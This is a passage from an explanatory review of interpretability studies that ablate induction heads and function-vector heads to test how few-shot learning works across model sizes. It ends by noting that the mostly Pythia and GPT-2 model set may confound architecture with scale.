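Two studies tested models with slightly more than seven billion parameters, but on tasks close to the behaviour that defines induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could detect patterns in its input after seeing ten examples. Removing one of the strongest induction heads made little difference, but removing more than three effectively disabled the ability. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removed up to 100 heads from models with seven to nine billion parameters and tested whether they could reproduce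 a list in order (serial recall). Induction heads should matter on such tasks whichever side is right about few-shot learning.

In the experiments at 70 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues added function vectors to a model but didn't remove its induction heads, and Yang and colleagues removed symbolic induction heads, not ordinary ones. Yin and Steinhardt also cite a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that removing induction heads from a model with 66 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy. But they didn't separate induction heads from heads that also carry function vectors.

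Between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, function-vector heads become more important for few-shot learning relative to induction heads. Assuming that this trend continues in much larger models would be another extrapolation from small models to large ones. The function-vector scores don't rise steadily with size. They are unusually high in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and very low in Llama 2 7B, the largest model in the comparison. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the architecture is partly responsible, including how many dimensions each head has. All but one of their 12 models are from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, so differences in design could easily look like effects of size.
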